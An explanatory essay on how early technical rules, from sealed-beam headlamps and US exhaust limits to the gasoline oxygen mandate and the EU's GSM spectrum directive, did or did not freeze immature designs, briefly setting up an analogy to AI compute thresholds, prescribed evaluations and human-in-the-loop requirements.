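# Early technical rules that froze immature designs, and what they imply for AI oversight mandates

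## What does it mean for a rule to freeze a design?

A rule freezes a design when it keeps one device or method in use after an alternative would serve the rule's purpose at least as well. Government rules for technical products can set the result a product must achieve, name the device that must achieve it, attach duties to a number such as size or power, or require a particular test or a particular person to check the product. Any of these can become outdated. Critics have said that rules on car exhausts, telephone networks and medical devices froze designs, and some now predict the same of laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They are sometimes right, but in other cases the early rule worked, officials changed it easily, or it pushed industry towards something better. The American rule on car headlamps is a useful first case because the product is simple and the official record covers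 decades.

### The sealed-beam headlamp

Early headlamps had a separate lens, reflector and bulb. The parts weathered badly, manufacturers sold them in many incompatible versions, and a local service station often had no match for a broken one. According to *Glare from Headlamps and other Front Mounted Lamps*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US car-safety rules, this shortage of matching parts led the states to agree "circa 1937" to standardise on the sealed beam. This is a closed glass unit containing the lens, reflector and filament. When any part fails, the owner replaces the whole unit with a new one of a standard size.

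Dubuque's *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, an enthusiast's history based on newspaper archives, dates the decision to 1939, when an association of state motor-vehicle administrators voted for a single 7-inch round lamp. Dubuque found no law that followed directly. Carmakers adopted the lamp by consensus for the 1940 model year, and some states wrote it into law over the next several years. Jalopnik's *Why Headlights Went From Warm And Yellow To Retina-Searing White* therefore oversimplifies when it says the law dictated these lamps from 1940. The federal requirement was shorter. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices and Associated Equipment* (1996), the federal lighting rule, Standard No. 108, took effect on January 1, 1968, and sealed beams stopped being the only legal type in 1983.

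Standard No. 108 required sealed-beam headlamps only by reference. NHTSA explained in a 1977 letter that the standard incorporated two documents from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), an industry standards body, and that both specified sealed beams. In this way, an engineering consensus from 1965 and 1966 became federal law.

The headlamp standard allowed a car only two round 7-inch lamps or four round 5¾-inch lamps, according to the Sixth Circuit in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1975). General Motors asked for rectangular lamps in late 1972, and NHTSA allowed them from January 1974, but in only one size. Ford and Chrysler then sought a larger change. McElroy (1982), in *Aerodynamic Headlamps. Beam Into New Car Programs*, reported that lamps shaped to the car's body could save over 22 million gallons of gasoline a year. On June 2, 1983, NHTSA amended the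 standard to allow headlamps of any outer shape with a replaceable bulb.

### One goal written five ways

The aim was to let drivers see at night without blinding anyone, and to keep the lamps easy to replace. Legislators could have written that aim into law in at least five ways, each of which would have allowed different lamps.

The sealed-beam rule was a design standard, a rule that specifies the device, method or material to be used. It permitted only the round lamps on its list, however well other lamps worked. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) observe in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* that detailed specifications may discourage innovation while spreading the best existing technology quickly. The sealed beam did spread quickly, and it replaced a variety of parts that were hard to find.

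A performance standard sets the result and leaves the means open. For headlamps, it might set a minimum and maximum brightness at fixed points in the beam. By Dubuque's account, European regulators limited glare and specified the light on the road without mandating any hardware. Under a rule like that, American carmakers could have used rectangular lamps and replaceable bulbs years earlier. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) divides such a rule into a requirement (the driver can see), a criterion (this much light at this point) and a test of whether the criterion is met. It also treats design and performance standards as two ends of a scale. A court remarked in 1988 that requiring a driver to see in the dark is hardly different from requiring lights; the paper replies that infrared equipment might one day do the job more cheaply.

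A performance standard can also demand more than any existing product can deliver, so that industry must develop something new. Such rules are called technology-forcing, and the usual example is the exhaust limits that led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. How much change a rule forces depends on its stringency, which Ashford and colleagues consider the most important influence on innovation.

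Legislators could instead have set a numerical threshold above which products carry a legal duty. A rule from the 1960s might, for example, have required a glare test for every headlamp above a certain wattage, without banning any. But wattage measures the electricity a lamp uses, which tracks its light output only while all lamps work alike. Halogen lamps reached American cars in 1979 and, according to NHTSA, used about two-thirds of the energy of the older type, though their makers generally did not intend them to be any dimmer or brighter. Some lamps as bright as the ones the drafters had worried about would have fallen below the threshold and avoided the test.

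A rule that prescribes a test can dictate a design even if the test looks neutral. Standard No. 108 required that a technician be able to aim the headlamp mechanically, without switching it on. Each sealed beam had three raised pads on its lens. The technician fitted a device against the pads and adjusted the lamp until the device showed it was straight. This was quick and accurate for a few standard lamps, but the requirement made any lamp without the pads illegal, no matter how well it lit the road.

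Finally, a rule could have required a human role. It might have obliged drivers to choose between high and low beam by hand, on the reasonable ground that the driver sees the oncoming car. Such a rule would have allowed any kind of lamp but banned automatic dimming. It would also have made the driver's own limits into limits on the product. In the 1970s NHTSA studied a three-beam system, with discouraging results, partly because nobody could devise a switch that let drivers pick the right beam instantly. An automatic selector might solve that problem, but the rule would have prohibited it.

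A rule can be called a performance standard and still restrict design. In 1966 Congress told NHTSA to write performance standards and stay out of design. When Chrysler argued that permitting only one size of rectangular lamp was much like a design restriction, the Sixth Circuit agreed that it was one "in a sense". The judges admitted there was "room for doubt" but upheld the rule, reasoning that a lamp the driver cannot replace does not perform, so uniform size is part of performance.

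### Frozen, locked in, or merely costly

Designs can also persist without a legal mandate. Lock-in is a state in which past investment makes switching to a better option too costly, whether or not a rule is involved. Canadian cars had sealed beams from 1940, although Canada's 1971 federal lighting standard did not mandate them and Dubuque found no earlier Canadian law that did. Manufacturers used them because they sold largely identical vehicles on both sides of the border. Citroën gave its Canadian cars European lamps by 1968 but returned to sealed beams in 1971, apparently to match its American models. Canada is an imperfect comparison because the American rule was part of the reason its cars used sealed beams, but it had no mandate of its own that it could repeal to change the design. In the United States, changing the rule had an immediate effect. Within weeks of the 1983 amendment, Ford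 had planned a replaceable-bulb lamp and lined up a bulb supplier.

A rule can also be expensive without freezing a design. The 1983 amendment required the new lamps to pass dust, corrosion and other environmental tests. Berndt (1983), NHTSA's chief counsel, confirmed to a French laboratory in *FMVSS Interpretation* that vented and unvented lamps were equally acceptable if they passed. Manufacturers had to pay for the tests, but they could still choose either design.

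It is fair to say that a rule froze a design only if three conditions hold:

1. The rule excluded or penalised alternatives.
2. At least one alternative was viable at the time, meaning that it would have served the rule's purpose at least as well.
3. The rule stayed in force after its reason had gone.

A rule freezes a design when it excludes a viable alternative after the reason for the exclusion no longer holds. If the rule excluded nothing, the design persisted because of lock-in or plain preference. If no alternative was viable, the rule only recorded the best available product. If the reason still held, the restriction was still justified.

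The sealed beam clearly meets the condition on exclusion. NHTSA acknowledged in 1973 that foreign manufacturers had redesigned the front ends of their cars to fit round lamps.

The evidence that viable alternatives existed is good for the headlamp's shape and construction and weaker for the light itself. NHTSA said in the same 1973 notice that it had no evidence that one shape was superior, and that European cars had used rectangular lamps extensively for ten years. Dubuque calls the European lamps of the 1950s and 1960s better all round, but Mortimer's *Headlamp Performance Factors Affecting the Visibility of Older Drivers in Night Driving* does not support that. Tests generally found that the American low beam lit the lane ahead and the right side better, while the European beam was slightly better on the left and produced less glare. Under good conditions the differences in visibility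 were small. It is fair to say that the European lamps worked "at least as well", but Mortimer's evidence does not support "far superior".

The condition about the rule's reason is the hardest to apply. In 1975 the judges accepted that if lamp sizes multiplied, small retailers would stop stocking the rarer ones and people would go on driving with a dead headlamp. The concern was real, and NHTSA never abandoned it, but the part that needed standardising changed. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes how the 1983 amendment standardised the dimensions of the bulb instead of the headlamp, so that any shop could still stock the replacement. European manufacturers had sold a standard halogen bulb, the H1, since 1962. So there was still a reason for uniform parts, but the reason for making the whole lamp uniform had gone, probably well before 1983. The sealed beam therefore counts as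 a frozen design for some part of the 1960s and 1970s, but not for the 1940s, when it was a good solution.

The amendment also moved some of the rigidity to a smaller component, the bulb. Berndt (1984), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, told another manufacturer that replaceable bulbs were still illegal in cars with four headlamps. NHTSA removed that restriction in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (1985), but did not approve the H1 bulb until 1997.

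### Why such rules last

Once a rule names a product, factories tool up to make it and shops stock it, and that spending becomes an argument for keeping the rule. Montgomery and colleagues add that naming a technology guarantees its sellers a market, which gives them a reason to defend the rule. NHTSA anticipated this problem when it allowed rectangular lamps. It made the permission expire in September 1976, warned carmakers that they used the new size at their own risk, and said that the cost of changing over again would not weigh materially in its final decision. Yet in the same notice it refused to consider any other dimensions until the trial ended, to protect supply channels.

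Staff and test equipment are a less visible obstacle to changing a rule. Garages and state inspection stations owned aiming devices built for lenses of known size, which no longer fitted once the amendment freed the shape of the lamp. According to NHTSA, adapters multiplied, errors crept in, and mechanics turned to aiming by eye or with optical devices. The American beam was too blurred at the edge for either method. More and more cars had misaimed headlamps. A committee of carmakers, repairers, state officials and makers of aiming equipment worked out a new method, which NHTSA adopted in March 1997, fourteen years after the amendment. A regulator that foresaw these problems could reasonably have hesitated to change the rule.

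Rulemaking procedure also delays changes. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Tofany* (1969), a case about a novel Chrysler headlamp, the Second Circuit estimated that a federal response to a new device could take several months at the very least, because regulators had to publish a proposal, hear comments and normally wait 180 days before a new standard took effect. After 1983 every new bulb had to go through the same procedure, which NHTSA (1995) called "costly and time-consuming for both industry and government"; the agency eventually let manufacturers file a bulb's specifications for acceptance instead. Procedure explains only part of the amendment lag, the time between when a rule stops fitting the technology and when it is changed. General Motors got its rectangular lamp legalised little more than a year after asking. The longer delay was probably the years before a large manufacturer with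 a finished product pressed for the change.

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is the general problem underlying these causes. While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are plain, factories, habits and institutions have grown up around it, and steering is slow and expensive. In 1939, state officials could choose any lamp, but they could not have known about halogen bulbs or the price of fuel in the 1970s. By the time their successors knew about both, the country was full of sealed beams. Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to wait.

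### Three mandates for AI

Lawmakers now face the early half of that dilemma with AI. Three kinds of requirement recur in their drafts and statutes, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a version of each.

A compute threshold applies legal duties to any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A typical threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Statutes usually use such a threshold to define a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available.

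Under a prescribed evaluation, a developer must run a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. The law may let the developer choose the test, or an official body may specify the method.

Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a person must approve or supervise an automated system's decisions, or be able to override them. These requirements apply mostly where a decision can seriously harm someone, such as when software screens job applicants or assesses a borrower's credit.

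## Did car-emission laws lock in the catalytic converter?

In 1970 the US Congress limited the pollutants in car exhaust without mentioning catalytic converters, which are canisters in the exhaust system that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The law put converters on about four in five new cars by the 1975 model year. Its deadline favoured the converter over engines that needed longer to develop, and in Europe a stricter limit set back an economical engine that carmakers in Britain had backed. Critics are therefore partly right that the law tied carmakers to one device and shut out engines that would have run cleaner on less fuel. But the best type of converter controlled nitrogen oxides better than its rivals did, and no law stopped a rival from returning once it could match the converter. A gasoline rule that Congress added in 1990 is a much better example of a law freezing a design.

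### What Congress required

The law covered three pollutants. Hydrocarbons are unburned or partly burned fuel, and carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns with too little oxygen. Nitrogen oxides form when combustion is hot enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in air to combine. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to make smog.

In the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, the U.S. Congress required cuts of at least 90 percent in cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons were due by the 1975 model year, measured against what the 1970 standards allowed. The cut in nitrogen oxides was due by the 1976 model year, measured against the actual emissions of uncontrolled 1971 cars. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) gives the resulting limits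 as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and about 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

No carmaker could meet the limits in 1970, and Congress knew it. Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor in the Senate, said that industries would have "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time", according to the National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards*. The limits were therefore technology-forcing, and manufacturers could choose the equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did prescribe the test, a set driving cycle in a laboratory, which Volkswagen cheated on decades later.

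The only exception Congress allowed was a one-year suspension of a limit, which a manufacturer had to request from EPA. EPA could agree only if the manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet the limit and effective technology was still not available. It also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. If EPA suspended a limit, it had to set an interim one that reflected the greatest control achievable with technology it judged to be available, a requirement that later helped the converter.

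### Why a three-way catalyst rules out lean burn

The simplest converter is the oxidation catalyst. Exhaust flows over a ceramic surface coated with platinum or palladium, which speeds up the reaction of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The reaction needs spare oxygen, so carmakers ran the engine on a "lean" mixture, with more air than the fuel needs to burn, or pumped air into the exhaust. Lead in gasoline ruins the metals, so the converter also depended on a separate requirement to sell unleaded fuel.

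Nitrogen oxides, unlike carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, must lose oxygen to become harmless. They lose it readily only when other oxygen is scarce and carbon monoxide is present to take it up. The dual-catalyst system therefore used two beds of catalyst in sequence. The engine ran slightly "rich", with a little too much fuel, at between about 13.8 and 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel by weight. In the first bed, carbon monoxide stripped the oxygen from the nitrogen oxides. A pump then added air, and the second bed oxidised the remaining carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

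A three-way catalyst converts nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in one bed, usually with platinum and rhodium. It works only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel, the ratio that supplies just enough oxygen to burn all the fuel. According to Dexter, the conversion of nitrogen oxides falls off sharply if the mixture is slightly leaner, as does the conversion of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons if it is slightly richer. Ordinary carburetors of the time could not hold the ratio closely enough, so the three-way system needed an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that continually corrected the fuel supply.

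A lean-burn engine runs far outside that window, on 18 or more parts of air to one of fuel. This saves fuel, and the extra air leaves little carbon monoxide or unburned fuel. But it also fills the exhaust with oxygen, which reacts with the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons on the catalyst, so most of the nitrogen oxides pass through unchanged. An oxidation catalyst works well on such an engine. A three-way catalyst isn't worth its extra cost, because it removes little of the nitrogen oxides. The engine itself has to keep them low. Very lean mixtures burn cooler and produce less of them, but they also burn slowly and unsteadily.

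Honda's stratified-charge engine, the CVCC, burned lean mixtures steadily. The spark lit a rich mixture in a small side chamber, and the burning jet from that chamber ignited the lean mixture in the main cylinder. The engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and EPA certified it in December 1972.

### The Academy's warning

A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in February 1973 that four kinds of engine could meet the 1975 limits: a conventional engine with an oxidation catalyst, a stratified-charge engine, a rotary engine with a device that burned off pollutants in the exhaust, and a diesel. The committee was worried about 1976 because carmakers were likely to have the dual-catalyst system ready in the greatest numbers, and it considered that system "the most disadvantageous with respect to first cost, fuel economy, maintainability, and durability".

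The committee estimated that the dual-catalyst system would cost about $260 a year more than a 1970 car, including fuel, maintenance and the higher purchase price spread over five years. It estimated that several other systems would cost less than $100 a year. The committee considered the stratified-charge engine the most promising and superior on all four counts, although carmakers might not have it in large numbers by 1976. It asked EPA and Congress to give the matter immediate attention.

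The government's own advisers thought that the rule, though open to any technology, was steering the industry to the worst one. The timetable explains much of this. Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009), in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation*, estimate that a carmaker needed two and a half to seven years to develop and launch a vehicle, even with known technology, and that most could change only one model range at a time. The act gave them about three and a half years. A carmaker could fit a converter behind the engines it already built, whereas Honda's approach meant changing the engines. Honda could do that because it made only a few small models, but General Motors could not have done it across its range in time. Tao and colleagues conclude that the short timescale and high penalties helped make the converter the preferred technology.

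Having two deadlines a year apart strengthened the effect. According to the National Academies' *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*, most manufacturers insisted that whatever they built for 1975 also be compatible with the 1976 limits. An oxidation catalyst was half of a dual-catalyst system, so a company that chose one for 1975 could add the other catalyst bed a year later. A company that chose a different engine would be betting that the engine could also meet the nitrogen oxide limit.

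The suspension clause also helped the catalytic converter. When EPA postponed the limits in 1973, it had to base the interim limits on available technology, and the oxidation catalyst was closest to mass production. Dexter thinks EPA set the interim limits to strongly encourage converters, especially in California. A performance standard with a short deadline can thus favour whichever technology is closest to ready, and a regulator who then adjusts the limit to suit that technology increases its lead.

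Being first does not fully explain why converters won. California certified three oxidation catalysts from independent suppliers in 1964. The carmakers had said they could do nothing before the 1967 model year, but they then found that they could meet the state's limits for 1966 by adjusting their engines and adding air pumps. Most of those measures cost as much as the suppliers' converters. Carmakers fitted converters only when the limits became too strict to meet by adjusting their existing engines.

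The Academy's preference for the stratified-charge engine also deserves some scepticism. After 50,000 miles on a compact car, the engine had cut nitrogen oxides by about 83 percent, short of the 90 percent the law demanded. The committee expected it to qualify for 1976, "at least in smaller engine sizes", but most American cars were not small. Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura (2006), in *The Timing of Technological Innovation*, say that the engine had serious drawbacks in power and fuel economy and that Honda passed EPA's test only with delicate tuning. Toyota built an engine under licence from Honda in 1975 but later gave up on the approach, and Honda itself eventually moved to converters. The Academy was probably right about the dual-catalyst system but too hopeful about the stratified-charge engine.

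### Slipping deadlines and the three-way catalyst

The government did not enforce the 1976 limit on schedule. EPA refused a suspension in 1972, but an appeals court ordered it to hold new hearings, and in 1973 it postponed the limits on all three pollutants by a year. Congress delayed them again in 1974. In early 1975 EPA granted another year over a fear, which proved unfounded, that converters might emit dangerous sulfates. In 1977 Congress settled on 1 gram of nitrogen oxides per mile from the 1981 model year, well above the original act's 0.4 grams. According to Zhu and colleagues, cars nationwide did not meet the 1970 standards until 1994.

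The delay probably spared the industry the dual-catalyst system. Carmakers met the interim limits with oxidation catalysts and reduced nitrogen oxides by feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine, which cools the flame. This worked for modest cuts, but as the nitrogen oxide limit tightened, it hurt fuel economy and performance more, so carmakers had a growing reason to look for something better.

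Engineers at Volvo, Saab, the parts maker Bosch and the catalyst company Engelhard already had a system that combined a three-way catalyst with an oxygen sensor. In June 1976 California's air regulator announced test results for a Volvo that used it. The car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the limit that American companies were calling impossible, and it used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. A year earlier, a General Motors vice president had dismissed the three-way catalyst as "a theoretical possibility". American companies reasonably objected that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that rhodium was scarce and that nobody had shown the system on a larger engine. The companies solved or reduced these problems within a few years. In the 1980 model year, 94 percent of new American cars had oxidation catalysts. In 1981, according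 to National Academies figures, 69 percent had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

Japan's experience suggests that a firm deadline mattered as much as the delay. Japan had copied the American limits and postponed the strictest one, on nitrogen oxides, from 1976 to 1978, but it refused to postpone it again. Zhu and colleagues trace that refusal to Honda's engine, which left-wing city governments and newspapers cited as proof that Toyota and Nissan could do better. The new prime minister, Takeo Miki, also needed a clean reputation. Toyota began selling cars with three-way catalysts in June 1977, and Nissan followed a month later. A year earlier, the president of General Motors had said that the company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards even if the government closed its plants or jailed someone.

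The big carmakers and the Academy wrongly doubted that converters could do the job in time, while Honda and the city governments backed an engine that could not meet the final limit. Congress would almost certainly have chosen the wrong device if it had named one, which is a good argument for a limit that names none. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, adds that the three-way catalyst needed a sensor and a computer to control the fuel. Engineers went on to use that electronic control to improve the whole engine, which no official had planned.

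It is hard, then, to call the American converter a design frozen by law. In 1975 the exhaust limits allowed other approaches, and about one new car in six had no catalyst. General Motors put converters on all its cars, including small ones that could have passed without them, because it wanted better fuel economy and had development costs to recover, which one observer put at about $215 million. Those reasons are closer to lock-in than to a legal mandate. The company also told Congress that the converter was ready, contradicting Ford and Chrysler.

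The nitrogen oxide limit did exclude an alternative, Chrysler's lean-burn engine, which ran at an air-fuel ratio of 18 to 1 and met the existing limits without a converter. Chrysler had planned to put it in 200,000 cars for the 1976 model year but cut the number to 65,000, and it became clear that the engine could not meet the 1977 nitrogen oxide limit on its own. Because it missed that limit, it did not serve the rule's purpose as well as a converter did. The reason for the limit also remained, since American cities still had smog. The American exhaust rules therefore do not meet the second or third condition for freezing a design.

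### Lean burn in Europe

The European argument is closer, because the emission limit there fell between what two technologies could do. Britain spent the 1980s defending lean burn. In March 1985 William Waldegrave, answering for the Environment Department, told Parliament that lean burn and similar technologies gave almost the same reductions on a new car as a three-way catalyst at less than half the cost, and that he expected them to do better over the life of a car (Hansard, 1985). That forecast was plausible, since catalysts wear out and owners neglect them, but it depended on engines still in development.

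The dispute came to a head in 1988 over small cars, for which several European governments wanted a stricter limit than Britain did. In July the British environment minister, Lord Caithness, said that their limit "would have effectively terminated development of the lean-burn engine" for relatively modest environmental gains (Hansard, 1988). In November the Community's ministers took a position that suited Britain, limiting small cars to 30 grams of carbon monoxide and 8 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined in each test. A lean-burn car with a simple oxidation catalyst could meet that limit.

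The European Parliament preferred stricter standards and threatened to reject the agreement. The European Commission then proposed limits of 19 grams and 5 grams for 1993. In May 1989 the British government gave way. According to Hansard, the roads minister, Peter Bottomley, told the Commons that the change would cost motorists money and reduce fuel economy, and that "some ground is lost by putting lean burn on the back burner". He said that manufacturers accepted the 1993 limits and objected only to an interim stage in 1991. Joan Ruddock, for the opposition, answered that the American lesson was to set the standards and let the technology follow. She also disputed the loss of fuel economy, citing research that found efficiency gains of 20 percent for lean-burn engines and 18 percent for cars with catalysts. Bottomley replied that she was comparing new engines with old ones, and that adding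 a three-way catalyst to a modern engine made it less efficient. His argument was stronger, because a three-way catalyst does prevent the engine from running lean.

Boehmer-Christiansen (1990), in *Vehicle Emission Regulation in Europe*, describes the outcome as the abandonment of a technology that Britain preferred. She expected private motoring to use more energy and cost more as a result, and considered the environmental consequences uncertain. But she thinks the British government was probably wrong to delay European decisions, which it did largely at the request of manufacturers, and that the delay may have weakened those manufacturers. West Germany had built environmental aims into its industrial policy earlier and gained an advantage.

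Lean burn's weakness was nitrogen oxides. In December 1988 Lord Brabazon, a transport minister, conceded in the House of Lords that lean burn alone was "not adequate" to meet the government's aims for the three pollutants together (Hansard, 1988). In the same exchange Viscount Hanworth said that lean-burn engines were almost as dirty as existing ones at high speed and under heavy acceleration. Brabazon was not aware of the problem, but it does occur in engines that switch to a richer mixture when the driver wants power. *Emissions Performance of Abatement Technologies Over the Proposed EEC Extra-Urban Driving Cycle* (1989) compared experimental engines and found that lean burn with an oxidation catalyst and the controlled three-way catalyst both cut emissions a great deal. Lean burn with the oxidation catalyst was clearly better on carbon monoxide, and the three-way catalyst was clearly better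 on nitrogen oxides.

Those results explain why the choice of number mattered so much. Carmakers could meet a limit of 8 grams with either technology, but the British government thought only one was practical at 5 grams. The Brussels rule therefore didn't need to name the three-way catalyst to have that effect. When only one of two products can meet a limit, the limit restricts the choice almost as much as a design standard would.

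Whether this froze the design depends on what the rule was for. If it was meant to reduce the three pollutants, lean burn did that less well, and the second condition fails. If it was also meant to reduce fuel use and carbon dioxide, lean burn was arguably the better engine in 1989, and the limits excluded it for the sake of a reduction in one pollutant. Ministers on both sides talked about carbon dioxide, but the exhaust limits did not cover it. A rule that covers only some of a product's effects will favour whichever design does best on those. That is a real drawback, but it is different from keeping an obsolete device in use.

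The form of the rule did allow lean-burn engines to return without a repeal. The first common European limits for cars of all sizes took effect in July 1992 and set a single figure of 0.97 grams per kilometre for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined, according to Defra's *Emission limit values for different vehicle types in Europe*. Engineers kept working on a catalyst that could remove nitrogen oxides from oxygen-rich exhaust. One type stores them, in a barium compound, for example, while the engine runs lean. A short burst of rich mixture then releases them and converts them to nitrogen. Carmakers began selling lean-burn engines again in the late 1990s. By then the obstacles were the fuel supply and the chemistry. Concawe, the European oil industry's environmental research body, noted that makers of these engines and catalysts wanted gasoline with less than 50 milligrams of sulphur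 per kilogram, because the storage catalysts needed clean fuel. The three-way catalyst still prevailed, and AECC's *Passenger cars & light commercial vehicles*, from the catalyst makers' trade association, describes it as universal on European gasoline engines.

### The oxygen rule for gasoline

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act again in 1990, it required gasoline sold in the cities with the worst smog to be a cleaner "reformulated" blend from January 1995. The law set a performance standard for how much the fuel had to reduce emissions, but it also prescribed part of the fuel's composition, requiring at least 2 percent oxygen by weight. Refiners could not sell a blend with less oxygen in those cities, however cleanly it burned.

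Congress did not say where the oxygen should come from, so refiners could use ethanol or several other compounds. Most chose methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE) because of its price and ease of handling. The Congressional Research Service's *MTBE in Gasoline* (2006) reports that 87 percent of reformulated gasoline contained MTBE in 1999, at about 11 percent by volume. MTBE dissolves in water far more easily than the rest of gasoline, moves quickly through soil and breaks down slowly, so when an underground tank leaked, the MTBE reached the groundwater first and stayed there. People could also taste and smell it at very low concentrations.

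A panel of experts that EPA appointed in 1998 found detectable MTBE in 5 to 10 percent of community water supplies in areas that used a lot of oxygenated fuel (*Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water*, 1999). Only about 1 percent had more than 20 parts per billion, and most of the rest were well below levels that worried health officials. But some suppliers stopped using their wells because of the taste.

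The oxygen rule explains only part of this. Catalytic converters required unleaded gasoline, and refiners had used MTBE since the late 1970s to replace the octane boost that lead had provided. In ten mid-Atlantic and northeastern states, the US Geological Survey found at least 1 microgram of MTBE per litre in 15 percent of water systems where the special fuels were in use and in 3 percent elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the areas differ in other ways, but it suggests that the mandate greatly enlarged an existing problem.

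The rule plainly excluded alternatives, and there is good though not perfect evidence that a viable one existed. In *Testimony of Michael P. Kenny*, Kenny told the Senate on behalf of California's air regulator that gasoline without added oxygen gave the same air-quality benefits as the oxygenated gasoline that federal law required in Los Angeles and Sacramento. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that oxygen additives probably did little to reduce ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The EPA panel was more cautious. It thought refiners could match the cuts in toxic pollutants without oxygen, but was less sure that every blend would do so, and wanted EPA to prevent any loss of the existing benefits. Oxygen did reduce carbon monoxide, by about 10 percent in some cities with a separate winter fuel programme. But as a way to reduce smog, the main reason for reformulated gasoline, the requirement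 had lost most of its justification by 1999 at the latest.

The panel told Congress in September 1999 that the 2 percent requirement "must be removed". Congress removed it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and EPA's *Removal of Reformulated Gasoline Oxygen Content Requirement* (2006) applied the change nationwide in May 2006. The amendment lag, counted from the panel's advice, was more than six and a half years. The oxygen rule meets all three conditions for that period and is the clearest case of a frozen design in American car-emission law.

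Part of the delay had little to do with air quality. The panel acknowledged that Congress had adopted the oxygen requirement partly for energy security and farm policy, and that Congress would probably look for another way to serve those aims. Ethanol comes mostly from Midwestern grain. Kenny warned that once California banned MTBE, the oxygen rule would in effect force refiners to put ethanol in 70 percent of the state's gasoline. The act that finally dropped the rule also required refiners to use 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion in 2012.

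Federal law never banned MTBE, yet refiners hurried to stop using it before the oxygen rule ended. They faced hundreds of lawsuits seeking to make them pay to clean up water supplies, and their defence was that they had used MTBE to comply with the rule. That defence would be harder to make once the rule was gone. They switched to ethanol within weeks, which caused temporary shortages and higher prices in the spring of 2006.

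## What happened when governments picked telecommunications technologies early?

A telephone's value depends partly on how many people and places it can reach, whereas a catalytic converter works just as well if no other car has one. Governments therefore have a reason to choose a single telecommunications technology that they did not have for exhaust systems. They tried this with mobile phones, colour television, digital signatures and computer networks. Europe's digital mobile system did well, although officials were slow to let newer systems share its frequencies. An American rule on analogue phones more clearly outlived its purpose. The early choices for television, signatures and networks froze almost nothing, because hardly anyone adopted the chosen technologies.

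### One band for one phone system

Most Western European countries built analogue mobile networks in the 1980s, often incompatible with those of their neighbours. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) reports that subscribers had trouble using their phones abroad. In 1982 CEPT, an association of European postal and telephone administrations, decided to develop a shared digital standard and set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials, GSM, later became the name of the system.

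CEPT told the European Commission that a shared system would need shared radio frequencies. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) then required member states to reserve two strips of spectrum near 900 megahertz (MHz) for a pan-European service by January 1, 1991. Governments also had to plan for the service to take over the rest of the band as demand grew, which the Council of the European Communities thought realistic within ten years.

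The directive required every member state to provide digital cellular service "to a common specification" so that subscribers could use it in one another's countries. It did not mention GSM or choose a method of radio transmission, and engineers had not finished the specification. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy GSM. The directive became a design standard only when the new European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) later completed the technical work.

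Reserving the band gave companies a reason to invest. CEPT's radio committee explained that manufacturers and operators needed confidence that the frequencies would be available on time across Europe (ERC, 1994). By the end of 1993, Europe had more than a million GSM users. By the time the United States finished its first auction of comparable spectrum in March 1995, every European country had at least one GSM operator.

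The reservation excluded rival systems, but for most of the 1990s none of them would have served its purpose as well. The main rival was code-division multiple access (CDMA), an American method. GSM gives each call its own time slot on a radio channel, while CDMA lets many calls share the channel at once and gives each a code that the receiver uses to pick it out. CDMA can usually fit more calls into the same spectrum. But it reached the market after GSM, and a country that chose it alone would have given up the common European service that the directive was meant to create.

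The situation changed with third-generation (3G) networks, which carried data much faster. Europe's version, the Universal Mobile Telecommunications System (UMTS), was a common European standard, so letting it into the 900 MHz band would not have split the market by country, but the directive still kept it out. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) that the directive obstructed technological progress. Operators had to run 3G on higher frequencies, whose signals travel less far and pass less easily through walls. They therefore needed more base stations, which raised costs and slowed the spread of mobile internet to rural areas.

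CEPT's specialists had been studying how to introduce UMTS since 1997, and in May 2006 they reported that it could share the band with GSM. In March 2007 they addressed concerns about interference in neighbouring bands. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2008. Parliament approved it the following May with 578 votes, and ministers approved it in July (EUbusiness, 2009). *Directive 2009/114/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) gave member states until May 9, 2010 to comply. About four years therefore passed between the finding that the two systems could coexist and the compliance deadline, and the legislative process took less than a year of that.

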